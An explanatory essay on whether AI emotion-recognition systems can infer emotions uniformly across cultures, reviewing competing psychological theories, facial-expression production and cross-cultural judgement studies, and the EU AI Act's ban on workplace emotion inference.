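# Can AI infer emotion the same way in every culture? The evidence for and against universal emotion categories

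## What emotion inference systems do, and two theories of what they infer

Emotion inference means assigning an emotion to a person from a face, a voice, a text or a description of a situation. People do this constantly, and since the 1990s engineers in affective computing have built software to do it too. Most of that software uses the same list of emotion words for everyone. Whether one list can work for everyone depends on what emotions are, which psychologists have debated for roughly 150 years without reaching agreement.

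Given an image of a woman scowling at her desk, an emotion inference system finds her face, converts the pixels into numbers, and compares them with patterns it learned from thousands of faces that human annotators had labeled with emotion words. It then scores every emotion word on its list and returns the one with the highest score, which in this example is "anger".

A woman who is scowling may well be angry, but she may also have a headache, be squinting at a spreadsheet, or be imitating someone. The image could be the same in each case, so it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Inferring anger from her scowl depends on an assumption about how scowls and anger go together, which could hold for the people in the training images but not for her.

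### Four tasks under one name

"Emotion recognition", the usual trade name, covers four tasks with different right answers. The most modest is naming a displayed expression. A literal answer would be something like "brows lowered, lips pressed", which a trained coder could check against the image. Most systems instead return an emotion word such as "angry", which amounts to saying that most annotators would call the face angry. That answer is correct if they would, regardless of what the person feels.

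A system that infers a feeling from someone's face is making a claim about that person, and a researcher would need other evidence to check it, such as the person's own report or knowledge of what had just happened to them. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* draw the legal line at this inference. Observing that a person is smiling does not count as emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy does, as does inferring from a frown or a missing smile that an employee is angry towards customers. Products can easily cross this line. The Irish Times column *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) recalls a prototype mood tracker for the office-space company WeWork that gave high scores to uncomfortable smiles, so it may have detected smiles fairly well while misjudging mood.

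A system can predict what someone would feel in a situation without seeing a face. For example, a language model might read that a manager has given a woman's project to a colleague, and answer that she would feel angry, humiliated or relieved. The standard for judging that answer is what people in that situation report feeling. Their reports will vary, and the mix of answers can differ between countries.

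A system that predicts what emotion an image evokes is inferring the viewer's emotion, which may differ from the emotion shown. A photograph of a crying child shows distress but may evoke tenderness. A picture of a national flag or a plate of pork will evoke different emotions in different audiences, so the right answer depends on whose reactions the researchers collected.

A good score on one of these tasks is weak evidence that a system will do well on the others, and culture can affect each task separately. Two populations might agree completely that the woman has "an angry face" but differ in how often people who make that face are angry.

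### Basic emotion theory

Basic emotion theorists hold that a handful of emotion categories evolved, that all humans have them, and that each has a characteristic expression. They usually trace their view to Charles Darwin's *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), which argued that human expressions descended from those of other animals. Darwin's account differs in part from theirs. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University and the theory's best-known critic, points out in *Was Darwin Wrong About Emotional Expressions?* that he described expressions as habitual gestures, once useful, that our ancestors had originally made on purpose.

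The modern version owes more to Silvan Tomkins, an American psychologist who proposed in the early 1960s that humans are born with a small set of "affect programs". In his theory, the right kind of event triggers a program, which produces a coordinated response in the face, voice and body. Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard built a research tradition on this idea using photographs of posed faces, which Ekman showed to people in Papua New Guinea. Ekman's early list had six categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Izard's list was longer. Commercial face-reading tools commonly use Ekman's six.

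For a basic emotion theorist, anger is a kind of response that natural selection shaped for a recurring problem, such as a rival who blocks the way. Serious versions of the theory allow angry people to make different faces. Barrett and Lida, who oppose the theory, explain in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields* that it gives each category a prototype with a family of variants around it. The variants must be similar enough to one another, and different enough from those of other categories, for an observer to tell which category a new case belongs to. In this theory, culture acts on these evolved responses. It affects what makes people angry, and it supplies display rules, the social norms about when to show, hide or exaggerate an emotion.

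A visitor to an unfamiliar culture should therefore find that angry people with no reason to hide their anger scowl, or make a similar expression, more than people in other states do. The visitor and the hosts should also read each other's faces better than chance from the first day. There would be strong evidence against the theory if angry people who weren't hiding it mostly made other expressions, or if people scowled just as often when they were concentrating or confused. It would also count against the theory if people with no exposure to Western faces, and no list of words to pick from, grouped faces quite differently.

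Display rules make such tests hard to interpret. If angry people in some village don't scowl, a theorist can always suppose that a local norm suppressed the scowl. Barrett and Lida ask how many exceptions a view like this can explain away before it fails. That seems a fair question, but researchers can answer it by establishing what the norm is before they look at the faces, or by studying people who believe that nobody is watching.

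James Russell, a psychologist at Boston College and another critic, calls basic emotion theory an elaboration of a folk theory that goes back at least to Aristotle in *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* (2015). Folk theories are sometimes right, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it may help explain why engineers could adopt the six categories without feeling that they had taken a side.

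### The theory of constructed emotion

Barrett's own account, the theory of constructed emotion, starts from the problem that signals from the body and the world reach the brain without any indication of their causes. A racing heart could come from a threat, climbing stairs or drinking a lot of coffee. According to Barrett and Lida, the brain handles this by prediction. It reassembles past episodes that resemble the present one and uses them to prepare an action and the bodily changes the action will need. It then checks the resulting expectations against incoming signals and can learn from any mismatch. The reassembled episodes form a category made for the occasion. If the person has learned to treat those episodes as anger, the present episode becomes an instance of anger.

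On this view, such episodes belong to the same emotion category because they share a purpose. Barrett and Lida mention removing an obstacle, punishing someone, winning a competition and feeling part of a group. None of these purposes requires a particular movement, so an angry person can scowl and shout, cry, freeze, laugh, or smile to intimidate. Some anger is even pleasant. An emotion category is therefore a population of varied cases, like a species in Darwin's biology. No actual case has to match the average, just as no American household contains the average 2.53 people. Similarly, a pattern that a machine-learning model extracts from many people's data may not occur in any one person.

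People learn their emotion categories from those around them. A child hears adults call a shouting father, a silent grandmother and a toddler on the floor "angry", and the shared word prompts the child to look for what the three have in common. A community with different words and different recurring situations will teach its children different categories.

A constructionist would expect scowls in an unfamiliar culture to have local meanings, which a visitor learns by learning the local situations. The culture might have no category that closely matches "anger". Barrett and Lida still expect order, because they think the variation follows the situations people are in. They think all people share the neural process that makes categories, and that culture always shapes what this process learns.

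It is harder to say what evidence would count against constructionism. Barrett and Lida write that the existing evidence, including findings that support the other side, is consistent with constructionism, and that constructionism predicts most of it. If the theory fits every possible result, it has the same fault they find in its rival. But it does predict far more variation in expressions than a theory of prototypes can accommodate. Constructionists would struggle to explain a single facial pattern that appeared in most cases of anger and seldom otherwise, across real episodes sampled widely from daily life in many societies, even among people who had never learned a concept like anger. Both camps accept that expressions vary, but they disagree about how much and why. The amount of variation matters most to anyone deciding whether to trust an emotion label assigned to a face.

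Barrett and Lida hold that emotions are real even though they are constructed. In one of their examples, a dandelion is a weed in a garden, food in a salad and a flower in a bouquet. The plant is real, and so is the difference between pulling it up and eating it, but it is a weed only in relation to people with gardens. Emotion categories are real in this relational sense. Barrett and Lida also hold that a culture can't turn emotions into anything it likes, because human bodies and surroundings limit how much they can vary.

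Constructionists hold that emotion involves more than valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is), although people often mistakenly think they reduce emotion to these two features. Fear and anger can both be unpleasant and highly activated, so valence and arousal are often not enough to distinguish them. Barrett and Lida treat both features as necessary to every conscious moment, including emotional episodes, but not as enough to make an episode fear or anger.

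### Positions in between

Appraisal theorists such as Magda Arnold, Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer hold that an emotion follows from how a person evaluates an event: whether it is new, whether it helps or hinders a goal, who caused it, and whether the person can cope. On this view, culture affects emotion mainly by shaping the evaluation. People in one office may see losing a project to a colleague as an insult, while people in another see it as routine, but people who evaluate it alike should feel alike. Some appraisal theorists also link single facial movements to single evaluations, such as lowered brows to an obstacle of some kind. That reading would fit the woman at her desk whether she is angry or just stuck on her spreadsheet. Barrett and Lida group the causal versions of appraisal theory with basic emotion theory, because most of the published research has looked for one fixed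 pattern per emotion. They concede that more recent work models variation.

Alan Fridlund, later with Carlos Crivelli, argued that facial movements are social signals used to influence whoever is present, rather than expressions of feeling. A scowl might mean "back off", whether or not the person scowling is angry. If they are right, designers would do better to build systems that predict what a scowling person is about to do, or wants others to do, than systems that infer anger.

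Steven Byrnes, writing from outside academic psychology, tries to reconcile the two theories in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an essay on their books. He argues that people have both innate reactions and learned emotion concepts. The reactions include vomiting, laughing, disgust reactions and the Duchenne smile, which tightens the muscles around the eyes, and he thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem control them. The concepts are mainly in the cortex, and people learn them as they learn any other concept. On this reading, Ekman was mostly writing about the reactions and Barrett about the concepts. Byrnes compares this to human hands, which are much the same everywhere even though languages divide up the body differently. One Amazonian language, for example, has an everyday word for the bump of muscle at the base of the thumb. Byrnes admits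 that the comparison is imperfect, because expecting to cry can make a person cry, while having a word for the bump doesn't change the thumb.

The essay is most useful in explaining why both camps keep claiming to be right. Any correlation above zero between faces and situations refutes the claim that expressions are pure convention, and any correlation short of perfect refutes the claim that each emotion word matches one innate program. Real correlations lie in between, so each side can refute the claim it chooses to test. A test's design can also favor one side. If an experimenter tells several stories about anger and then asks which of two photographs shows it, correct answers count against pure convention, but they don't show that the participants already had the concept, because the stories may have taught it to them. Asking people to sort photographs into piles with no further instruction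 has the opposite bias, since people may know what a scowl means and still not think of sorting by it.

It is less clear how far real opponents hold the views being attacked. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Was Darwin Wrong About Emotions?*, Barrett describes the view she opposes as holding that "people scowl only when they're angry". Byrnes thinks Ekman mostly didn't believe anything so strong. Barrett replied that Byrnes's essay caricatured the classical view and that weaker versions are wrong too. The proposal also doesn't fully settle the dispute, because Byrnes's best evidence concerns smiling, which blind babies do without being taught, and evidence that smiling is innate doesn't show that scowling in anger is.

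### How universal is universal enough?

"Emotions are universal" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement arises because people use evidence for a weaker version of the claim to support a stronger one. The table lists four versions, ordered roughly from weak to strong. The order isn't strict, since two cultures could have the same category of anger but show it differently.

| Grade | What all cultures would have in common | What a product could then report |
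|---|---|---|
| Shared valence and arousal | States run from pleasant to unpleasant and from calm to activated, and observers can roughly place a person on both scales | "Unpleasant, activated" |
| Above-chance agreement | Observers match expressions to emotion words more often than guessing would allow | That the expression carries some information |
| Shared categories | Each culture has a category covering much the same instances as "anger" | A label that means the same to users everywhere |
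| Identical mapping | The same expression goes with the same feeling, equally often | "This person is angry" |

Agreement among observers can be well above chance and still be low. With six words to choose from, guessing would be right about 17% of the time. If 35% of observers in some population chose "anger" for a scowl, that would be about twice the rate of guessing and, with enough observers, strong evidence that the link between scowls and anger isn't purely a convention. But 65% would still have chosen something else. Even near-total agreement among observers wouldn't establish what the person feels. Barrett and Lida note that cultures may have similar stereotypes of an emotion while the people in them express it in many different ways.

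A culture-blind model gives the same output for the same input, whoever the person is. If its output "angry" is meant as a claim about how someone feels, that claim requires the strongest grade, or something close to it. People must scowl about as often when angry, and about as rarely when not, in every population where the product is used. A vendor could make a weaker claim that requires less. "Most viewers would call this an angry face" requires shared categories and similar habits of judgement among the viewers, and "this person seems displeased" requires only a shared reading of valence. But employers who buy such tools want to know how their staff feel, and according to The Irish Times, the start-up Imentiv AI already offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices.

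In the European Union that use is illegal. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions at work or in education, and the European Commission counts recruitment as work. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm, but not from the content of written text. It exempts medical and safety uses, which the Commission interprets narrowly, allowing a tool that assists an autistic employee but not one that detects burnout. A call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. Recital 44 of the Act gives as one reason that expressions "vary considerably across cultures and situations, and even within a single individual". However, the ban applies regardless of accuracy, so a system that worked equally well for every culture would still be illegal in an office. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to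 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from early 2026, found no announced enforcement. When the Union amended the Act in July 2026, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, it added new prohibitions and, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back none already in force. Emotion recognition in other settings counts as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The United States has no equivalent ban.

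## From feeling to face: whether the same emotion produces the same expression

A scowl can reveal anger only if angry people scowl and people who aren't angry mostly don't. Psychologists use the term production research for the study of the faces people make when they feel something, as opposed to how observers interpret those faces. Production researchers study how closely feelings and expressions are linked, and whether that link varies between cultures. The link could be equally strong in Japan and Canada but too weak in both to infer emotion from a face.

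### Four tests for a scowl

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, proposed four tests that a facial movement should pass before anyone calls it the expression of an emotion. Their review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. Two of the five researchers, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, had themselves published experiments that treated posed scowls as the expression of anger, and they offered those experiments as examples of a flawed approach.

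Reliability is how often people scowl when they are angry, written p(scowl | anger) in probability notation. Barrett and colleagues call the evidence strong if the rate is between 70% and 90%, moderate from 40% to 69%, and weak from 20% to 39%. They adapted these cut-offs from research on how observers label faces. The cut-offs are conventions, and someone who thinks scowling reliably expresses anger could reasonably ask why they should also apply to how often people make the expression.

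Specificity is how rarely people scowl when they aren't angry. A scowl isn't specific to anger if people also scowl, more often than chance would predict, when they are confused, have indigestion or want to influence somebody. High reliability is of little use without specificity. A man who scowls all day scowls every time he is angry, but his colleagues can't use his scowl to tell when he is angry.

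Generalizability is whether both results hold in other studies, outside the laboratory, and in other populations, including infants, people blind from birth and people in small, remote societies. If scowls passed the first two tests only among healthy adults in the United States, we could call them expressions of anger only in that group.

Validity is whether the people researchers counted as angry were in fact angry. No measure can check this without depending on someone's judgement. Skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same during anger, and the patterns of brain activity found for anger in one study don't reappear in the next. So researchers rely on what participants say they feel, or assume they know what a film clip makes people feel. Barrett and colleagues found so little work on validity that they reviewed only the evidence on the other three tests. This gap doesn't favor either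 side, because weak agreement between faces and self-reports could mean that faces are poor guides to feelings or that people are poor at reporting what they feel.

An emotion inference system works in the opposite direction from the reliability test. It starts with a scowl and estimates p(anger | scowl), the probability that a scowling person is angry. That probability depends on reliability, specificity, and the base rate, which is how often people in that setting are angry.

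### How often the predicted face appears

Researchers running such tests need a way to describe a face without naming an emotion. Most use the Facial Action Coding System, or FACS, which Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Trained coders list the "action units" they see in a photograph or video, each of which corresponds roughly to one muscle or group of muscles. Action unit 4 lowers the brows, 5 raises the upper eyelids, 7 tightens the lids, and 23 tightens the lips. Together, these four are one standard definition of the angry face.

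Barrett and colleagues tabulate several definitions of the angry face from published research. One has only units 4 and 7, while another drops 7 and adds a raised chin and pressed lips, so the "predicted face" shifts a little from study to study. Darwin stipulated these configurations, drawing on sketches by the anatomist Charles Bell and photographs by the neurologist Duchenne, and later psychologists adopted them. Nobody derived the angry face by filming large numbers of angry people.

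In a typical production experiment, participants look at a photograph or short film clip chosen to evoke an emotion such as disgust, then rate their feelings on a list of adjectives while coders score their faces. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of this kind in three meta-analyses covering Ekman's six emotions. When they counted only full expressions coded with FACS, the predicted face accompanied the emotion in about 13% of cases. The figure rose to 23% when they included partial expressions and other coding systems. The average correlation between how strongly people reported feeling an emotion and how strongly they made the predicted face was .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. In an earlier version of the work, with 76 studies and 4,487 participants, the rates for individual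 emotions ranged from 11% to 35%, so none of the six rises above "weak" by the cut-offs above.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy disagreed in a published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They pointed out that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than about three quarters of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They also thought it would have been even larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols's main analyses had included studies that tracked the same person across several emotions, and had counted studies of "amusement" as studies of happiness.

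Both sides rely on much the same numbers. A correlation of .30 is respectable in psychology and is good evidence that feelings and facial expressions are related. But squaring it shows that differences in how strongly people felt account for only about 9% of the variation in their expressions. A correlation of this size can support a theory and still be of little use to an employer who wants to know what one employee feels. The complaint about studies that track the same person still seems important. Some people's faces move much more than others', which would hide a link between feeling and expression within each person. If that link exists, a system that had learned one person's habits might do considerably better than one used on strangers.

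These meta-analyses also don't establish specificity, which depends on how often the predicted face appears without the emotion. Most studies don't report this, so nobody could calculate an overall rate. This matters because a scowl would still be strong evidence of anger if angry people scowled only 13% of the time but other people almost never did.

There are reasons to doubt that a facial expression is specific to one emotion, meaning that people who don't feel the emotion almost never make the expression. People can deliberately make a Duchenne smile, the supposed sign of genuine happiness, when they aren't happy. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) reproduces a photograph of Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Her brows are furrowed, her eyes are pinched shut and her mouth is wide open, as if in terror. One photograph can't show how often such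 mismatches happen, so a study that counted them provides better evidence on specificity.

### Actors with a scene to play

Studies of posed expressions often give participants a single line, such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it", and ask them to make the face that goes with it, which comes close to asking for the stereotype. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) instead used 604 photographs of 155 actors performing detailed scenes. In one scene, a biker walks out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The photographer Howard Schatz had written the scenes and taken the pictures for two books.

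A group of 839 people in the United States read the scenes without seeing the faces, and rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions. The team assigned each scene to its highest-rated emotion, which gave 128 anger scenes, 94 fear scenes and only two for awe. Three certified coders then scored the faces by hand, because software had systematically miscoded some of the action units. To compare an actor's face with the predicted one, the team calculated a match score:

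m = (2 × action units in common) ÷ (action units in the actor's face + action units in the predicted face)

Suppose the predicted angry face has units 4, 5, 7 and 23, and an actor lowers his brows (4), tightens his lids (7), raises his upper lip (10) and parts his lips (25). The faces have four units each, eight in total, and share units 4 and 7. Each shared unit counts once for each face, so m = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. A score of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match.

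For nine of the 13 emotions, the median score was below 0.4, the team's threshold for moderate reliability. Happiness reached 0.50, fear and surprise 0.44, and awe 0.63, although awe had only two scenes. Actors playing anger scowled about 30% of the time. About half of the scowls in the collection came from scenes about something other than anger, and scowling was still the most specific of the nine expressions for which the team could calculate specificity.

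A system that labeled every scowl in these books "angry" would be wrong about half the time. That is still better than chance, because anger scenes made up only 21% of the collection. If scowls had nothing to do with anger, only about a fifth of them would have come from anger scenes.

When Le Mau and colleagues kept only the 444 most intense scenes, the match scores barely changed, but the average share of false positives across the nine expressions rose from 58% to 77%. This is the most surprising result, because basic emotion theorists expect the characteristic faces to be clearest when emotion is strong. The researchers attribute it to the intense scenes also being more complicated and evoking several emotions at once.

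They also had an algorithm group the scenes by their full profile of emotion ratings, without giving it the 13 categories. This produced 80 groups, 34 of which had moderately consistent faces. Only one of those 34 resembled the predicted face for fear, and another resembled a blend of fear and surprise. The team suggests that consistent faces are tied to detailed situations more than to single emotion words. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team chose the number of groups that made the faces most consistent, and most of the tightest groups contained two to four photographs.

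The study also depends on how closely acting resembles feeling. *Faking It Isn't Making It* argues that posed faces can't test production at all, because there is no emotion to compare with the display. Le Mau and colleagues argue that actors earn their living by being believable. But an actor sitting for a book of portraits has some reason to avoid the obvious face, which would lower the match scores. Disagreement between coders would lower them too. When two coders scored the same photograph, their median match was only 0.71, so a score of 0.4 is not as poor as it would be if 1 were attainable. All the actors were working in English in North America, so the study bears on how closely emotion and expression are linked there, but can't show whether the link differs elsewhere.

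### Cultural differences and display rules

*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, most of which recorded spontaneous expressions. It concluded that production is "largely universal". Spontaneous expressions were broadly alike across cultures and differed mainly in intensity and frequency, while posed expressions differed more.

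In the review's summary, 14 of the 21 studies found at least one cultural difference, including all four that only asked people to pose. Six of the seven that found none recorded spontaneous expressions, so the contrast between posed and spontaneous faces does seem real. But several of these studies were small, and finding no difference among a few dozen people is not strong evidence that none exists.

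Cultures can be alike without each emotion having its own facial expression. Linda Camras and colleagues provoked 72 eleven-month-old babies from European American, Japanese and Chinese families by gently holding their arms still and by showing them a growling toy gorilla. The babies reacted in largely similar ways across the three groups, but the researchers found no clear relation between particular facial configurations and fear or anger. These findings would not support a claim that software can detect anger from a person's face.

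Universalists can attribute cultural differences in expression to display rules, which lead people to adjust a shared first reaction. Researchers can test this by checking whether people from different cultures make similar expressions when they are alone or caught off guard, and different ones once they have an audience and a moment to compose themselves.

Friesen tested this in the early 1970s by showing stressful films to 50 Japanese and American students. The two groups made a similar range of expressions. But when a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their negative feelings with smiles, while the Americans' faces stayed much the same. Outside the laboratory, David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham studied 84 athletes from 35 countries as they won or lost medal matches at the 2004 Athens Olympics. The athletes' first expressions were similar across cultures.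 Within a few seconds, those from collectivist cultures, which emphasize group harmony, masked their emotions more, while those from individualistic cultures showed them more.

The timing matters because critics suspect that display rules can explain away any result. Here the theory predicted when the differences would appear, and the prediction was correct. Barrett interprets such cases differently. She thinks the surroundings help cause the expression, rather than adjusting a ready-made signal. A student watching a film alone and a student sitting near a professor are in different situations, so on her view neither expression is more genuine. The athletes' shared first reaction is harder for her to explain, although people from 35 countries are unlikely to share a more similar situation than winning an Olympic match.

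Neither interpretation helps a face-reading system much, since the camera records the smile either way. Employees are under strong display rules all day when they deal with customers or managers. But display rules can't easily account for the low rates that Durán and Fernández-Dols found. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, where people have less reason to hide their disgust at a film clip than they would to hide their anger at a boss, although the experimenter's presence may also lead them to hide what they feel.

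Posed expressions show what people have learned about how an emotion should look. In one study, 108 students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States posed 22 emotions. The core movements were consistent across cultures, but the researchers also counted 104 "accents", each specific to one culture, such as an open-mouthed pucker of the lips in India for positive emotions and a lowered head in China for negative ones. Expressions posed by students from Quebec and Gabon differed more for emotions that mostly arise between people, such as anger, contempt and shame, than for fear and disgust.

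In a study of 65 Japanese adults, participants could make the standard Western faces when copying a photograph. When they had only a scenario to go on, they made those faces less clearly, and their disgusted faces lacked the wrinkled nose that the standard definition requires. Software that requires a wrinkled nose to detect disgust would have missed it in these faces.

### Athletes who are blind

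If people learned their expressions by watching others, people blind from birth should make different ones. In a 2009 paper, Matsumoto and Willingham compared sighted Olympic athletes with blind athletes at the 2004 Paralympic Games, some of them blind from birth. They found no differences between the groups in individual facial movements or in the combinations associated with emotions. The blind athletes moved their heads and eyes more, but their facial expressions differed between victory and defeat just as those of sighted athletes did.

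A related study in Gallant and colleagues' review examined pride and shame in 140 sighted and blind athletes. Displays of pride were consistent across cultures, but athletes from individualistic countries showed less shame, which fits the idea that people there learn to hide it.

The expressions of athletes born blind are probably the best evidence that some expressions don't depend on visual learning. An athlete who smiles after a victory without ever having seen a smile is a serious problem for the view that smiling is pure convention. Other kinds of learning are still possible, since blind children hear how people respond to them and adults may tell them to smile. The evidence also comes from winning and losing, which are intense, public and easy to tell apart. Like the smiles of blind babies, it is of little help in judging whether scowling in anger is learned.

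### Six million videos

The laboratory studies are small, and the athletes were all reacting to the same kind of event. Cowen and Keltner, with colleagues at Google, tried to get around both limits by using neural networks to analyze six million public videos from 144 countries. Many people cite their paper, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (*Nature*, 2020), as the strongest evidence for universality.

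*Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes how the team built the network it needed to label expressions. Raters searched for video clips likely to show 28 kinds of expression. Annotators then watched each clip, with one face highlighted, and marked which of the 28 they saw. The team gave them no training, examples or definitions because it wanted the impressions of ordinary viewers. The network learned to reproduce their labels from how the face moved over time. The study then focused on the 16 expressions on which the network had performed best in a separate test, including amusement, awe, pain and triumph.

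In the first experiment, the team applied this network to three million videos uploaded from mobile phones, which are more likely than professional footage to contain natural behavior. A second network used each video's title, description and images to classify what it was about. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports that the second network distinguished 653 contexts, including weddings and weight lifting. The team then calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each context in each of 12 world regions. Faces labeled "amusement" appeared more often in videos of practical jokes, "awe" with fireworks, "triumph" with sporting events and "pain" with weight lifting.

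The first experiment risked circularity because the context network's input included the faces. The network might have classified a video as a practical joke partly because somebody in it was laughing. For the second experiment, the team therefore identified the contexts of another three million videos from the accompanying text alone. The results were much the same.

The main finding is that the associations between expressions and contexts were "70% preserved" across the 12 regions. This figure is easy to misread. It summarizes how similar the regions' overall patterns of association are. Each region's pattern can be laid out as a table with a column for each of the 16 expressions and a row for each context. Each cell contains a correlation showing how much more or less often that expression occurs in that context than elsewhere. To compare two regions, the team correlated their tables,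 which Cowen and Prasad call a second-order correlation.

The 70% figure does not mean that people make an amused face at 70% of practical jokes, or that a system reading their faces would be right 70% of the time. It is also not quite accurate to say, as Yasmin Anwar did in a University of California press release, that people from different cultures "share about 70 percent of the facial expressions" they use in various situations.

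These claims are far apart. Suppose amused faces appeared in 3% of practical-joke videos and 2% of other videos in every region. The pattern would be identical everywhere, yet 97% of the joke videos would contain no amused face. The measure also doesn't capture the overall strength of the associations. If every association were half as strong in one region as in another, the two regions' tables would still correlate perfectly. A culture whose display rules dampened all expressions equally could therefore look identical to one without such rules.

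The team also used canonical correlation analysis to check that the 16 expressions weren't just a few broad patterns, such as pleasant and unpleasant, under different names. Each expression had its own associations with contexts, and these held across regions. This counts against the suggestion that only valence and arousal carry over between cultures.

Critics have objected that the network learned its labels from English-speaking raters. If those raters misread faces from other cultures, the network would repeat their mistakes six million times. The team replied in part by testing the network on a separate dataset, where it performed consistently across the demographic groups represented. But that dataset used similar labels, so the result can't rule out a bias shared by both sets of annotators.

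A better defense is that the finding holds even if the labels are wrong. Suppose the face that English speakers call "awe" isn't awe in Indonesia. People in Indonesia and Brazil would still make that face around fireworks, and mislabeling it could not have created that pattern. But English labels can hide differences. If a region has an expression of its own that the annotators had no word for, it could not appear in the results, and neither could the 12 categories that the study dropped. The finding that 16 expressions occur in similar contexts therefore doesn't rule out others that don't.

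A harder problem is that the study measured contexts, not feelings. Wedding guests all over the world may smile because they are happy, or because they know they should. Fridlund's view that faces are social signals predicts the same pattern. Cowen and Prasad are fairly careful in describing their results, saying that expressions are preserved "to a degree" in similar contexts and that up to 30% of the pattern varies between regions. Neighboring regions were also more alike than distant ones, which they take as a sign that the spread of culture affects what expressions mean.

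Cowen and colleagues later collected the missing reports of feeling. Their 2024 experiment recorded 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan, who described their feelings in English or Japanese. The reports contained 21 distinguishable dimensions of feeling, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. Many movements differed in intensity between Japan and the other regions but accompanied similar feelings. This evidence is more relevant to emotion inference than studies linking expressions to contexts such as weddings and fireworks, and it supports a common core across the three regions. However, all three are rich and industrialized, and "predicted" means only that facial movements carried some information about a feeling, not that they identified it. Individuals also varied greatly in their reactions to the same video.

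### What a camera can conclude

These studies suggest that emotions are only weakly linked to facial expressions everywhere, and in broadly similar ways in the countries studied. This problem is different from the Western bias people usually worry about in face-reading software, because a system could treat Japanese and American faces equally and still be wrong about most angry people in both countries.

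A system that detects a scowl can report lowered brows and raise its estimate that the person is angry. How much to raise it depends on the setting, and the production studies provide no general figure. The absence of a scowl is weaker evidence. If angry people scowl around 30% of the time, most angry people on camera at any moment won't be scowling, so "no anger detected" would be a poor basis for deciding that a customer is content.

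Inferring emotion from expressions is safer when averaging over many people. A film studio could probably learn which of two jokes made an audience in Toronto laugh more, because individual differences in expression tend to cancel out across a few hundred faces. Comparing Toronto with Tokyo would be less reliable. Fewer or fainter smiles in Tokyo could mean that the audience there was less amused, or that people there show the same amusement less, and the studio couldn't tell which from the faces alone.

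The evidence doesn't support labeling a stranger "angry" from a photograph without knowing the situation, whatever the culture. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* describes how researchers generally validate the face datasets behind such labels by asking whether most people give each face the same emotion word, despite little evidence that people make those faces when they feel the emotion.

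## From face to judgement: whether observers in different cultures see the same emotion

Researchers who validate a face dataset by checking that most annotators agree are assuming that other people would agree too. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1960s by showing the same photographs to people in different cultures and asking what the person in each one feels. Because most of the faces are posed, the answers can show whether people in Namibia or Japan would choose the same word for a scowl as people in Boston, but not whether scowling people are angry. Even a system that claims only to report how a face looks to others depends on people agreeing across cultures.

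Basic emotion theorists also treat these judgements as evidence about evolution. A facial signal is of little use unless others can read it, so if natural selection shaped certain expressions, it should also have shaped people's ability to recognize them.

### The Papua New Guinea studies

In the 1960s, Ekman and Izard each found that people in a range of Western and Eastern countries mostly chose the same emotion words for the same photographs. Tomkins was advising both men without telling either about the other. Ekman (1993) recalls this as an unwelcome surprise that helped the science by producing independent replications. But everyone they had tested could have learned from the same films and magazines what an angry face is supposed to look like. Ekman therefore turned to the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who had no written language and had seen far fewer such images.

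In the first study, published in 1969, Ekman, Richard Sorenson and Wallace Friesen showed people photographs of faces and asked them to match each face to a word from a short list of emotions. Some of the Fore answered in Pidgin and others in their own language. The team also tested the Sadong of Borneo and people in the United States, Brazil and Japan. A textbook chapter, *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, reproduces the results. The table below gives the percentage who chose the expected word for each face or, if another word was the most common answer, that word and its percentage.

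| Face | United States | Japan | Fore (Pidgin) | Fore (own language) | Sadong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
| Anger | 69 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Fear | 88 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Sadness | 73 | 74 | 55 | "anger", 56 | 52 |
| Surprise | 91 | 87 | 38 | "fear", 45 | 36 |
| Disgust | 82 | 82 | 29 | 44 | "sadness", 26 |

For most faces, the Fore and the Sadong chose the expected emotion more often than they would have by guessing (about 17%). Except for happy faces, though, they chose it much less often than Americans did. Most Fore who answered in their own language called the sad face angry.

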